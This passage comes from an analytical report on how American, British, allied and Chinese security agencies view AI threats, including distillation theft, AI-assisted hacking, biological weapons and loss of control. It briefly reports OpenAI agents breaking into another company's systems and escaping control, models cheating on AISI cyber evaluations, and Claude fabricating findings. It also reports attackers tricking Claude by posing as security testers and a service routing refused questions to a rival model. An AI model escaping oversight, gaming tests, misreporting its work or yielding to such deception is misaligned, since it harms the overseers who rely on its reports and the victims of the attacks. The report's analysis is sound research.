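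Ratcliffe, the head of the CIA, said that no approach to new technology is free of risk and that the agency had to be aggressive. Someone who mainly feared that the models themselves might go badly wrong would probably want longer security checks. He did say that humans must still make the important choices, but he spoke much more about speed to his audience of technology suppliers. He also admitted that he couldn't predict how fast or how far AI would advance. His remarks show that he thinks AI is extremely important to national power, but they are very little evidence of how likely a disaster is.

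### From copied models to hacked networks

The agencies have been most specific about theft. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies copying American AI models through distillation. A developer using this technique sends a stronger model a very large number of requests and trains its own model on the answers. The copy can gain some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the research cost.

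ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had been extracting abilities from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies hid the source of their requests by using cloud platforms and resellers, some of them in a grey market of "transfer stations" that bypass geographic restrictions. They also used techniques for drawing out a model's hidden reasoning. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered it.

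In their March assessment, the agencies called China the most capable competitor and listed its strengths, but did not include copying American models among them. In September they said that distillation had helped Chinese companies narrow the gap and reduce their costs. The advisory contains names, dates and methods, so it is far easier to check than a sentence about controlling machines. AI companies needed that detail because the agencies were asking them to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share their findings with one another.

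Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, told CNBC on 16 October that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had "significant technical capability" and that the United States needed to stay ahead of them, Frudd reports. He was speaking after the first meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that he leads. The agencies named the same four countries in their March chapter on cyber threats, but named only China on the AI page. Clayton did not rank the four, and a country can have capable hackers without being able to build a frontier model.

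Most of the worries he discussed were about digital infrastructure, including the systems behind water, electricity and national defence. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, he said of existing cyber threats that "Superintelligence amplifies those", using the government's new name for AI. He also warned that anyone can put open-source models to "nefarious" use after their release. As remedies, he mentioned strengthening vulnerable systems and staying ahead of hostile actors.

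By then, AI agents at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems without anyone ordering them to, and some industry leaders were calling for slower development. In his reported answers, Clayton still discussed only human adversaries, though he may hold views about autonomous systems that he was not asked about.

The press has also reported an attack of the kind Gabbard and Clayton described. American officials told *The New York Times* that hackers linked to China had used an AI tool called Artex to get into sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The tool automates attacks and lets its users target several organizations in quick succession, according to Digi24's *Cum ar fi folosit hackeri asociați cu China inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report that draws on the newspaper and on Reuters. The FBI and CISA declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said that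 China opposes hacking. If the officials are right, AI has helped a familiar adversary do the same kind of spying faster. However, their account is a press disclosure, which carries less authority than a published assessment.

### The House committee and the failure of imagination

The House Intelligence Committee made a broader case for worrying about AI in its review of the reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, published on 31 August 2026. The commission that investigated the attacks had blamed a "failure of imagination", meaning that officials did not take seriously a threat unlike the ones they knew. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor, argued in testimony to the committee that AI presents "a similar kind of challenge" because it is advancing faster than institutions are adapting. The committee used his testimony to support its view that policymakers lack urgency.

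The argument has some historical support, since agencies do tend to prepare for the last attack. But it applies equally well to any danger that officials have neglected. The neglected danger in 2001 turned out to be real, but many imagined threats never arrive, and analysts can't use the argument to decide which ones to take seriously. To address this problem, the 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to make imagination routine, for instance by having some analysts play the attacker and by agreeing in advance on the warning signs of an attack. Doing the same for AI would give analysts specific warning signs to check against the evidence.

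One of the committee's twenty recommendations deals with "black swan" risks from AI, meaning rare events with huge consequences that almost nobody expected. The committee believes that advanced models "amplify existing risks, most prominently in the terrorism space", and that they could make it significantly easier for rogue actors to carry out more destructive attacks. Its example is a terrorist who uses a model to help build a biological weapon. AI companies try to prevent such misuse, but the committee considers it difficult to control fully.

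"Black swan" is an odd name for this danger, because the 9/11 Commission had already stressed the risk of terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction, and the committee itself says that preventing it has been a major concern ever since. AI might change how easy the weapons are to make. The recommendation also covers only people who misuse AI. The committee does not discuss there an AI system that causes a disaster without a human attacker, which would be a better example of a threat outside the existing categories. It did urge the agencies to adopt AI faster themselves, with rigorous testing and human oversight.

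The review sets out legislators' views on what the agencies should do. Both parties took part, and the committee's members see classified material, but the discussion of AI relies heavily on outside witnesses. The review therefore does not prove that the intelligence community has concluded that AI will help terrorists build biological weapons. The agencies' own assessment, five months earlier, made no such judgement.

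### Does AI only magnify existing threats?

The journalist Ken Klippenstein's reading is that American agencies think AI magnifies threats they already knew about, and much of this record fits that view. Gabbard said that AI would accelerate cyber threats, Clayton said that it amplifies them, and the March assessment describes armies using AI to find their targets faster.

The agencies are also interested in AI as a source of national power. On the AI page of the March assessment, they wrote more about leadership, chips and China's ambitions than about any attack. Ratcliffe also used his comparison with nuclear weapons to make a point about national power. A country that fell behind in AI might be weaker in every other field, which is a larger claim than saying that AI helps hackers.

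The remarks on control are a more direct problem for Klippenstein. The 2021 report treats runaway AI as a danger in its own right, along with machines that "autonomously violate" American interests. These passages are few and short, so he could fairly reply that they have had little influence on the agencies' other publications. But they do show that some officials have thought of AI as more than a magnifier of other threats.

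The documents probably differ partly because they cover different periods. The Council mentioned runaway AI when looking twenty years ahead. The annual assessment mainly covers the next year, and over a single year almost any new technology will look like a better tool for people who are already hostile. An analyst who expected AI to become uncontrollable in the 2030s could therefore have agreed with everything on the March page.

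The one-year period doesn't fully explain the lack of a long-term AI forecast. In the same document, the agencies forecast the number of missiles that will threaten the United States in 2035 and discussed China's goals for 2049. Their introduction also allows for cases where attention now "may help head off greater threats in the future". They could have added a paragraph on where AI might be in ten years, with a probability and a level of confidence. Perhaps they couldn't agree on one, or thought that nobody knows enough to write it. A classified estimate may contain such a forecast, and it could show that the agencies take loss of control much more seriously than they have said in public, or that they have studied the idea and think it very unlikely.

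## What have British, other allied and Chinese security services said?

The head of MI5 said publicly in October 2025 that AI systems might one day escape human control, five months before the American agencies wrote about keeping control of "the machines". British officials have since said more about loss of control than the American agencies have, although they still focus mostly on terrorists and hostile states. The allied cyber agencies have concentrated on hacking. Chinese documents discuss both loss of control and the concern that other countries will cut China off from the technology.

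### MI5's warning of October 2025

Sir Ken McCallum gave the warning in his annual threat update on 16 October 2025. Most of the speech was about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He raised AI near the end as "one last risk I can't ignore", according to the full text in Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025).

He began with current uses of AI. Would-be terrorists were trying to use it for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks. MI5 was also using it, for example to search a large collection of photographs for the one showing a gun, or a suspect's messages for a phrase that revealed an assassination plot.

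McCallum then turned to autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He called these "potential future risks" and said MI5 needed to "scope out" the subject, which suggests its work is at an early stage. He said he was wary of hype, was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and was on the whole a tech optimist.

He was much more specific about other threats. He said the number of people MI5 was investigating over state threats had risen by 35 percent in a year, and that the service had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran. He gave no case, type of system or date when he discussed autonomous AI. The speech is good evidence that MI5 had started to think about loss of control, but it doesn't show that the service had found any sign of it.

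### The Lords debate

Holden (2025), reporting the speech for Reuters, put the warning and the disclaimer in the same opening sentence. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate in Parliament by calling the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", and quoted McCallum's words about autonomous systems but left out the disclaimer. McCallum had not mentioned superintelligence, and he had put autonomous AI last in a long list of threats.

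Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech, according to Westminster Brief's *Lord Fairfax of Cameron*. ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Because of its help, the debate was not independent support for MI5's warning, though his argument may still be right.

Lord Leong replied for the government that advanced AI was "more than just a technical matter" and had become relevant to national security, the economy and public safety (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)). He added that McCallum's warning was not about panic. For the opposition, Viscount Camrose asked first for a shared definition of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Later that month, the government acknowledged in another Lords answer that people still disagree about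 how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can build it (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

Officials can't require companies to report an event that nobody has defined. RAND Europe made this point about loss of control in a government-commissioned report in July 2025. It wanted governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting loss of control, developers to prepare ways of containing it, and governments to consider making reports compulsory.

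Before the debate, the House of Lords Library told peers that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. It also cited a December 2025 finding by the AI Security Institute that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade control were improving. Both statements predate the OpenAI agents' escape in the summer of 2026. The escape was limited and people regained control, but the statement that AI systems could not yet undermine human control would now need more qualification.

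### McCallum's second warning

In his next annual update, on 13 October 2026, McCallum ranked the ways people might misuse AI and attached "greatest weight" to its potential to change the stakes on biological weapons. LBC reports that he said AI might give dangerous knowledge to people who now lack it, or generate pathogens that nobody has seen before. He said that neither the misuse he feared most nor the spread of such knowledge had happened yet.

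His emphasis on unsophisticated attackers is open to dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London thinks states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". She thinks a beginner with a chatbot would still lack the materials, equipment and practical skill.

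McCallum then discussed the risks from AI itself. He called these the alignment problem, which is researchers' term for the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people intend. A year earlier he had presented the subject as one to scope out, but now he said it deserved serious attention and was getting it inside MI5.

He still gave no probability for any of this, though the service does estimate the likelihood of terrorist attacks. In April 2026 Britain raised its terrorism threat level to "severe", which means an attack in the next six months is highly likely, according to NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*. That judgement covers a set period and uses a term from the official scale, so people can check it afterwards.

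The new AI Threat Assessment Centre may produce judgements of that kind. Constantin reports that it is MI5's third such unit, after those for terrorism and state threats, and that its staff include experts on loan from the AI Security Institute and from the crime and cyber agencies that work with it. McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities". This is a sensible task for an intelligence body, because many people who talk about AI are selling something or campaigning.

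Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the centre but thought McCallum gave too little attention to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which she believes do much to radicalise young people. If she is right, some of the damage comes from commercial software that has been in use for years and has little to do with frontier AI.

### GCHQ and MI6

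The head of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, called AI "an unstoppable force" in a lecture on 27 May 2026, according to AM 920 The Answer's *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia* (2026). She was speaking at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The phrase suggests that Britain will have to adapt to AI because nobody can hold it back.

In her speech in Qatar, Blaise Metreweli of MI6 called for international safeguards, which assumes that governments can still influence how the technology develops. Her statement is compatible with the GCHQ chief's if she wanted to steer AI rather than stop it. But neither chief published an assessment with her speech, so readers cannot tell whether GCHQ and MI6 see the danger differently or just chose different words.

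### How Britain divides the work

The AI Security Institute studies the models. One of its teams works on control, meaning ways to stop a system from causing harm even if it is trying to. For example, a second AI system can monitor the first and flag suspicious behaviour for a person to check. Another team funds alignment research and is looking for methods that need little human supervision, since people will not be able to check everything that future systems do.

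The National Cyber Security Centre deals with the networks that such models might attack. It also publishes forecasts, including one that attackers will likely use AI against old technology in critical infrastructure by 2028 (RUSI). MI5 knows about the people who might want to do harm. It also runs the National Protective Security Authority, which advises companies on guarding valuable intellectual property, which would include the inner workings of an AI model.

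A smaller office, the Central AI Risk Function, coordinates efforts to make AI risks less likely and less damaging. It was set up in autumn 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. MI5 and the police would clearly handle an AI-assisted plot, but it is less clear who would lead if a company lost control of its own model. This is because the institute can test models but cannot order a company to shut one down.

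Britain's published risk documents treat AI mainly as a long-term problem. The National Risk Register plots acute risks, which are sudden events such as a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, by likelihood and impact. The government deals separately with chronic risks, which gradually wear down the economy, society or national security. AI was one of 26 chronic risks in an analysis it published in 2025.

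This classification suits a slow increase in fraud or disinformation but fits an AI catastrophe poorly, because one could happen within days. If criminals used AI to black out a city, the register would cover it as a cyberattack, but it has no obvious entry for an autonomous system that did the same without orders. The public therefore has no official estimate of how likely that is, though the government's longer, classified assessment may contain one.

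### What the Five Eyes agencies meant by "months"

On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on AI. Six officials signed it:

- Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre
- Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- Catriona Robinson, head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre
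- Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre
- David Imbordino, who leads cybersecurity at the NSA
- Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA

Five of the six, all except Andersen, work for electronic intelligence agencies, based on the parent bodies given in the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) statement. All six are responsible for defending networks, and they wrote advice for company bosses, not a threat assessment.

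The agencies say that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and will transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. The best-known line comes next, "The timeline is not years, it is months", so they expect this change within months. Near the end, they also say that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months.

Some press coverage went further than the agencies did. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported a warning that models capable of "wreaking havoc" were "months away" from being publicly available, and connected it with products from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agencies did not predict when any model would become public, and they did not name a company or a model. The reporters drew that inference themselves, with some grounds, since they noted that open-source models have run six to eight months behind the leading companies.

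Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the statement underscored what his committee had heard about China being months or even weeks away from matching American models. The statement doesn't mention China or any other country.

The line about months is hard to test as a forecast because the agencies did not say what the industry currently expects, so nobody can establish when a model has exceeded those expectations. "Anticipated" is not on the American or British probability scale, and the agencies gave no level of confidence. Their statement contains no incidents, test results or figures. CyberScoop notes that the agencies cited no classified sources, though they may well have had some.

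The Five Eyes cyber security agencies want leaders to connect fewer of their organisations' systems to the outside world, install security updates faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They admit that none of this is new. They also encourage defenders to use AI themselves, for instance to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Following this advice would make a company safer even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, so weak evidence for the agencies' timeline for AI is not a good reason to ignore it.

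British ministers have taken the same approach. The *Security minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* includes a pledge that commits companies to making cybersecurity a board responsibility and demanding basic security certificates from their suppliers.

The joint statement does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. It tells software vendors to make secure products but does not ask AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities or delay releasing them. These omissions are understandable in a document about cyber defence, but they mean that the five countries' most prominent joint text on frontier AI is about coping with powerful models once they exist.

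### Canada and Australia

Canada's cyber centre had made part of this case in more detail in 2024. In its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025–2026*, it said that AI was lowering the skill attackers need and improving the quality and scale of their attacks, partly through more convincing fraudulent messages. This applies the threat amplifier view to crimes already familiar to Canadians.

Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security service ASIO, looked ahead to 2030 in his annual threat assessment of February 2025. He emphasised the danger that people would use AI to spread disinformation, including deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) that would erode trust in institutions. A short time horizon may partly explain why the American agencies said almost nothing about loss of control, but it can't explain Burgess's emphasis, because he was looking five years ahead.

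### China's security texts

China's Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and domestic counterintelligence. In August 2025 it warned the public on the social network WeChat about data poisoning, which means planting false or harmful text in the material a model learns from. It cited research in which a training set with 0.01 percent false text increased a model's harmful output by 11.2 percent. The ministry was worried about the effects on financial markets, public order and medical advice.

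*China's National Security in the New Era*, a white paper that the State Council Information Office published in May 2025, sets out the priorities behind such warnings. The Chinese government calls political security the fundamental task of national security, by which it mainly means protecting the rule of the Communist Party. It can therefore treat false information from a chatbot as a security problem, even if the same error would only be embarrassing elsewhere. The white paper also accuses Western forces of trying to contain China.

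China's most detailed public text on AI dangers is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025. It came from the national cybersecurity standards committee and computer emergency centre, under the direction of the internet regulator. None of these bodies is a spy agency, and the framework is non-binding guidance.

The Chinese framework discusses loss of control more openly than the American assessment of 2026 does. It says a future system might acquire resources for itself, copy itself and compete with people for control, and it recommends that humans keep the final say. It also warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is close to McCallum's greatest worry. But it does not estimate how likely any of this is, so it shows little more than that Chinese officials consider loss of control worth planning for.

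The Chinese framework also treats foreign pressure as a risk, stating that some countries use export restrictions and other barriers to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. The American agencies, which are concerned about chips and copied models, are on the other side of this rivalry, and an American official might describe the same restrictions as protection.

### Whom each government fears, and what it wants to do

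The table compares the emphasis in each government's published texts and speeches.

| Source | Main actor | Main harm | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Loss of technological leadership, and theft of models | Stay ahead, adopt AI faster and protect American models |
| Britain | Terrorists, with AI itself as a further concern | Biological weapons | Test models, assess the threats and make the country more resilient |
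| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Unnamed hackers | Faster and more sophisticated cyberattacks | Better basic security, with AI to help defenders |
| China | Hostile foreign forces, and countries that restrict technology | Political instability and loss of supplies | State supervision and human control |

The differences partly reflect each agency's job and country. MI5 investigates terrorists, so it thinks about how they might use AI, while the cyber agencies focus on cyber threats because pathogens aren't their main job. The United States has the leading AI companies and worries about losing that position. Britain has less of a lead to protect, which may leave its officials freer to discuss dangers that come from the models themselves.

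British and Chinese officials' views are closest on loss of control, because neither side blames it on a foreign enemy. In principle, this makes it easier to cooperate on than chips or espionage. But each government would still have to believe what the other said about its most advanced systems, which are the same systems their intelligence services want to find out about.

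## How could states or terrorists use AI to cause catastrophic harm?

American, British and allied officials mostly describe AI as a threat amplifier, and a simple model shows what that claim involves. Expected harm, meaning the average damage over a period such as a year, depends on how many attacks people attempt, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

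AI could raise any of these numbers. A group that had given up on hacking might try again, a group that used to fail might succeed, or an attack that once hit one company might hit hundreds. AI could also lower them by helping defenders.

### Why many weak attackers can matter more than a few strong ones

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five skilled state teams each attempt one serious attack a year and succeed 40 percent of the time. Amateurs make 2,000 attempts a year in total and succeed once in a thousand attempts. AI then raises the state teams' success rate by half, to 60 percent, and the amateurs' rate tenfold, to one in a hundred.

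| Attackers (invented figures) | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State teams without AI | 5 | 40% | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| State teams with AI | 5 | 60% | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Amateurs without AI | 2,000 | 0.1% | $200 million | $0.4 billion |
| Amateurs with AI | 2,000 | 1% | $200 million | $4 billion |

AI adds $1 billion a year to the expected damage from the state teams and $3.6 billion a year to the expected damage from the amateurs. The state teams were already skilled, so they had less room to improve. Even if they never failed, their expected damage would reach only $5 billion a year.

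The result depends heavily on how much the amateurs improve. If AI raised their success rate by half, as it did for the state teams, they would add only $200 million. They would have to become 3.5 times as successful to match the state teams' extra $1 billion. Evidence that AI helps amateurs somewhat is therefore not enough to show that they are the bigger danger.

Expected damage also differs from catastrophic risk. The amateurs' $4 billion in expected damage comes from about twenty separate attacks, which a large country could survive. If one in a thousand successful amateur attacks became a catastrophe, AI would raise the chance of a catastrophe in a given year from about 0.2 percent to about 2 percent. If amateurs cannot cause a catastrophe, AI would lead to much more crime without increasing the catastrophic risk from them.

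The model does not cover attackers' motives. States usually have reasons to hold back, since their victims can retaliate, while a terrorist group that wants mass deaths may have none. In the model's terms, McCallum of MI5 and the researcher Filippa Lentzos disagree mainly about which attackers AI makes more likely to succeed, unsophisticated ones or states and well-resourced groups.

### How a break-in could become a national emergency

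Most cyberattacks harm one organisation at a time. To disrupt a whole country, attackers would have to disable many important systems at once, or one that many others rely on, for longer than people can manage without them.

AI could help attackers find software flaws sooner. A software company needs time to write a fix, and its customers need time to install it, so an attacker who finds a flaw early has longer to use it. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned in June 2026 that AI was shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used in an attack. Automation could then let a small team attack dozens of targets at once.

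A successful cyberattack does more damage when many organizations share the same infrastructure. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It stopped work at a major shipping line and a large drug company. Attackers can therefore already cause international disruption through a single weak supplier, even without modern AI.

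States have also prepared for such attacks without relying on AI. *25 Years After 9/11*, the defence analyst Jones's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that got into American critical infrastructure. China apparently had both the access and a military reason for wanting it. AI might change how many countries or groups could do the same.

### The 32-step network test

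Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI can carry out a long cyberattack by itself. It built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

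In April 2026 AISI directed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to attack the network ten times. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that the newer Mythos Preview finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That result is more relevant to power and water systems, because Cooling Tower includes the kind of computer system that controls industrial equipment.

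Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, a 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent, and with 6 successes it is about 26 to 88 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the improvement between the versions could be partly luck. However, a single complete run shows that a model can finish the task.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended systems.

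*AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes another test, in which AI systems attacked simulated networks with better defences. They completed a fair number of realistic attacks, but they often missed hidden ways in, did well on one run and badly on the next, and fell for decoys set up to catch intruders. Such failures may not matter to a criminal who can try thousands of small companies, but they probably would to a state that wants to cut off a rival's power at the start of a war, because an early alarm could ruin the plan.

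Models also sometimes cheat when tested. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. If testers miss the cheating, they can credit a model with an attack it did not really carry out.

Lower costs let more people attempt such an attack. The Decoder reported that a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The cheaper models are less capable. GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on the 32-step test, but both fell well short of finishing it.

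In AISI's wider cyber tests, the downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading ones. If that gap holds, within months of Mythos Preview's appearance criminals would have an equally capable model, and no company would be monitoring how they use it. AISI cautioned that its measurement does not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

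The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The company judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

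The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, which included looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators got it to cooperate by claiming to be security testers. In one part of the campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

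A team that needs so little time for each target can attack many more of them, so the case mainly supports the idea that AI increases the number of attempts. AI's effect on the chance of success is less clear. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

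The evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It could see what the hackers asked Claude to do, which few outsiders could, but it did not name the victims or explain publicly why it attributed the campaign to China. It also could not show how many organisations the same group would have broken into without AI. An intelligence agency might know these things. The campaign was espionage and did not cut off anyone's electricity or water.

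Since then, weaker attackers appear to have adopted similar methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers hackers ranging from a Russian espionage group to a lone political activist using stolen access to AI models. It reports that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that technical skill no longer separated low-risk attackers from high-risk ones, and that how well they coordinated their AI tools mattered more.

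These findings fit the example of the 2,000 amateurs, but they cover only people whom one company caught. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical. It also had a commercial interest in how the public saw its models and safeguards, because it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

One of the September cases shows how attackers can use AI to reach many victims through shared infrastructure. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, criminals claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. If they could have switched thousands on or off together, they might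 have strained the local grid, but they were after money.

There is good evidence that AI speeds up computer break-ins, and some evidence that it helps less skilled people carry them out. The claim that such attackers could keep power or water off across a whole country is an inference, because no public case or test covers everything they would have to do. They would have to get past real defenders, understand many different industrial systems, and do more damage than engineers could quickly repair.

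### Biological and chemical weapons

A disease that spreads from person to person could turn one successful attack into a worldwide disaster, doing much more damage than most cyberattacks could. The attacker would still need a way to release the weapon, as well as the materials and practical skill that Lentzos thinks a beginner would lack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but a competent attack with the same resources might have killed far more.

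AI could help attackers most directly with knowledge and planning. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Department of Homeland Security to study whether people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department warned in a 2024 report that advancing AI could lower the barriers to attacks with these weapons for people at every level of skill. It also warned that AI, together with gaps in US rules on biological and chemical research, could make both deliberate and accidental harm more likely.

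In the report, officials judged where the technology was heading before anyone had run a large laboratory trial. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The models available in 2024 are now far behind the best ones, so the report is mainly useful as a record of what worried the government then.

By early 2025 AI models were doing very well on written tests. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about solving problems in their own specialties. These scores did not show whether a beginner with the same model could do the laboratory work, because a person can know the right answer and still ruin the experiment.

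Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks resembling parts of the process for making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

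Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because the trial had only nine successes in total. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues estimated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

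Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, though the difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached the intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, in 21 of 22 cases. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned in advance.

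Experts had expected AI to have a much bigger effect in the trial, which found no clear benefit from it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The trial paper reports forecasts of 27 percent success with AI and 12 percent without it. The respondents overestimated both groups' success.

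The trial may overstate or understate the real danger. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and switched off the models' usual safety filters. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined group could practise for longer. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and there appears to be no comparable published trial of 2026 models.

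Developers have become less confident about the newer models. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the point where they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current ones. The company had gone further in June in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

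These statements are about people with skill or resources, while the trial studied only beginners. They are also a company's assessment of its own product. An outside body with access to the full test results could better judge whether they are accurate.

Anthropic's September report contains five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support weapons development. In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help applying for a grant to fund research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The request came through a service that hid its users' locations, and the service's developer later set it up to send a rival company's model the questions that Claude refused. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant to cause harm.

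The cases show that researchers find AI useful for sensitive work and that some people will go to considerable trouble to avoid safeguards, but not that anyone built a weapon. Safeguards are less useful if attackers can download a model or a rival state steals one. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

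The evidence therefore supports the view that AI helps with planning and research for biological weapons, and suggests that it gives beginners a modest benefit in the laboratory. The claim that AI would take a terrorist group all the way to mass casualties is an inference. There is even less evidence on chemical weapons, since Hong and colleagues tested only biological tasks and the published Anthropic cases are about viruses and toxins. Making a chemical weapon raises different practical problems, so results from one field may not carry over to the other.

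### Decision time in war

Several countries can already do catastrophic damage with nuclear weapons. The main concern about military AI is that it could make a war more likely to start or spread by giving leaders less time to think.

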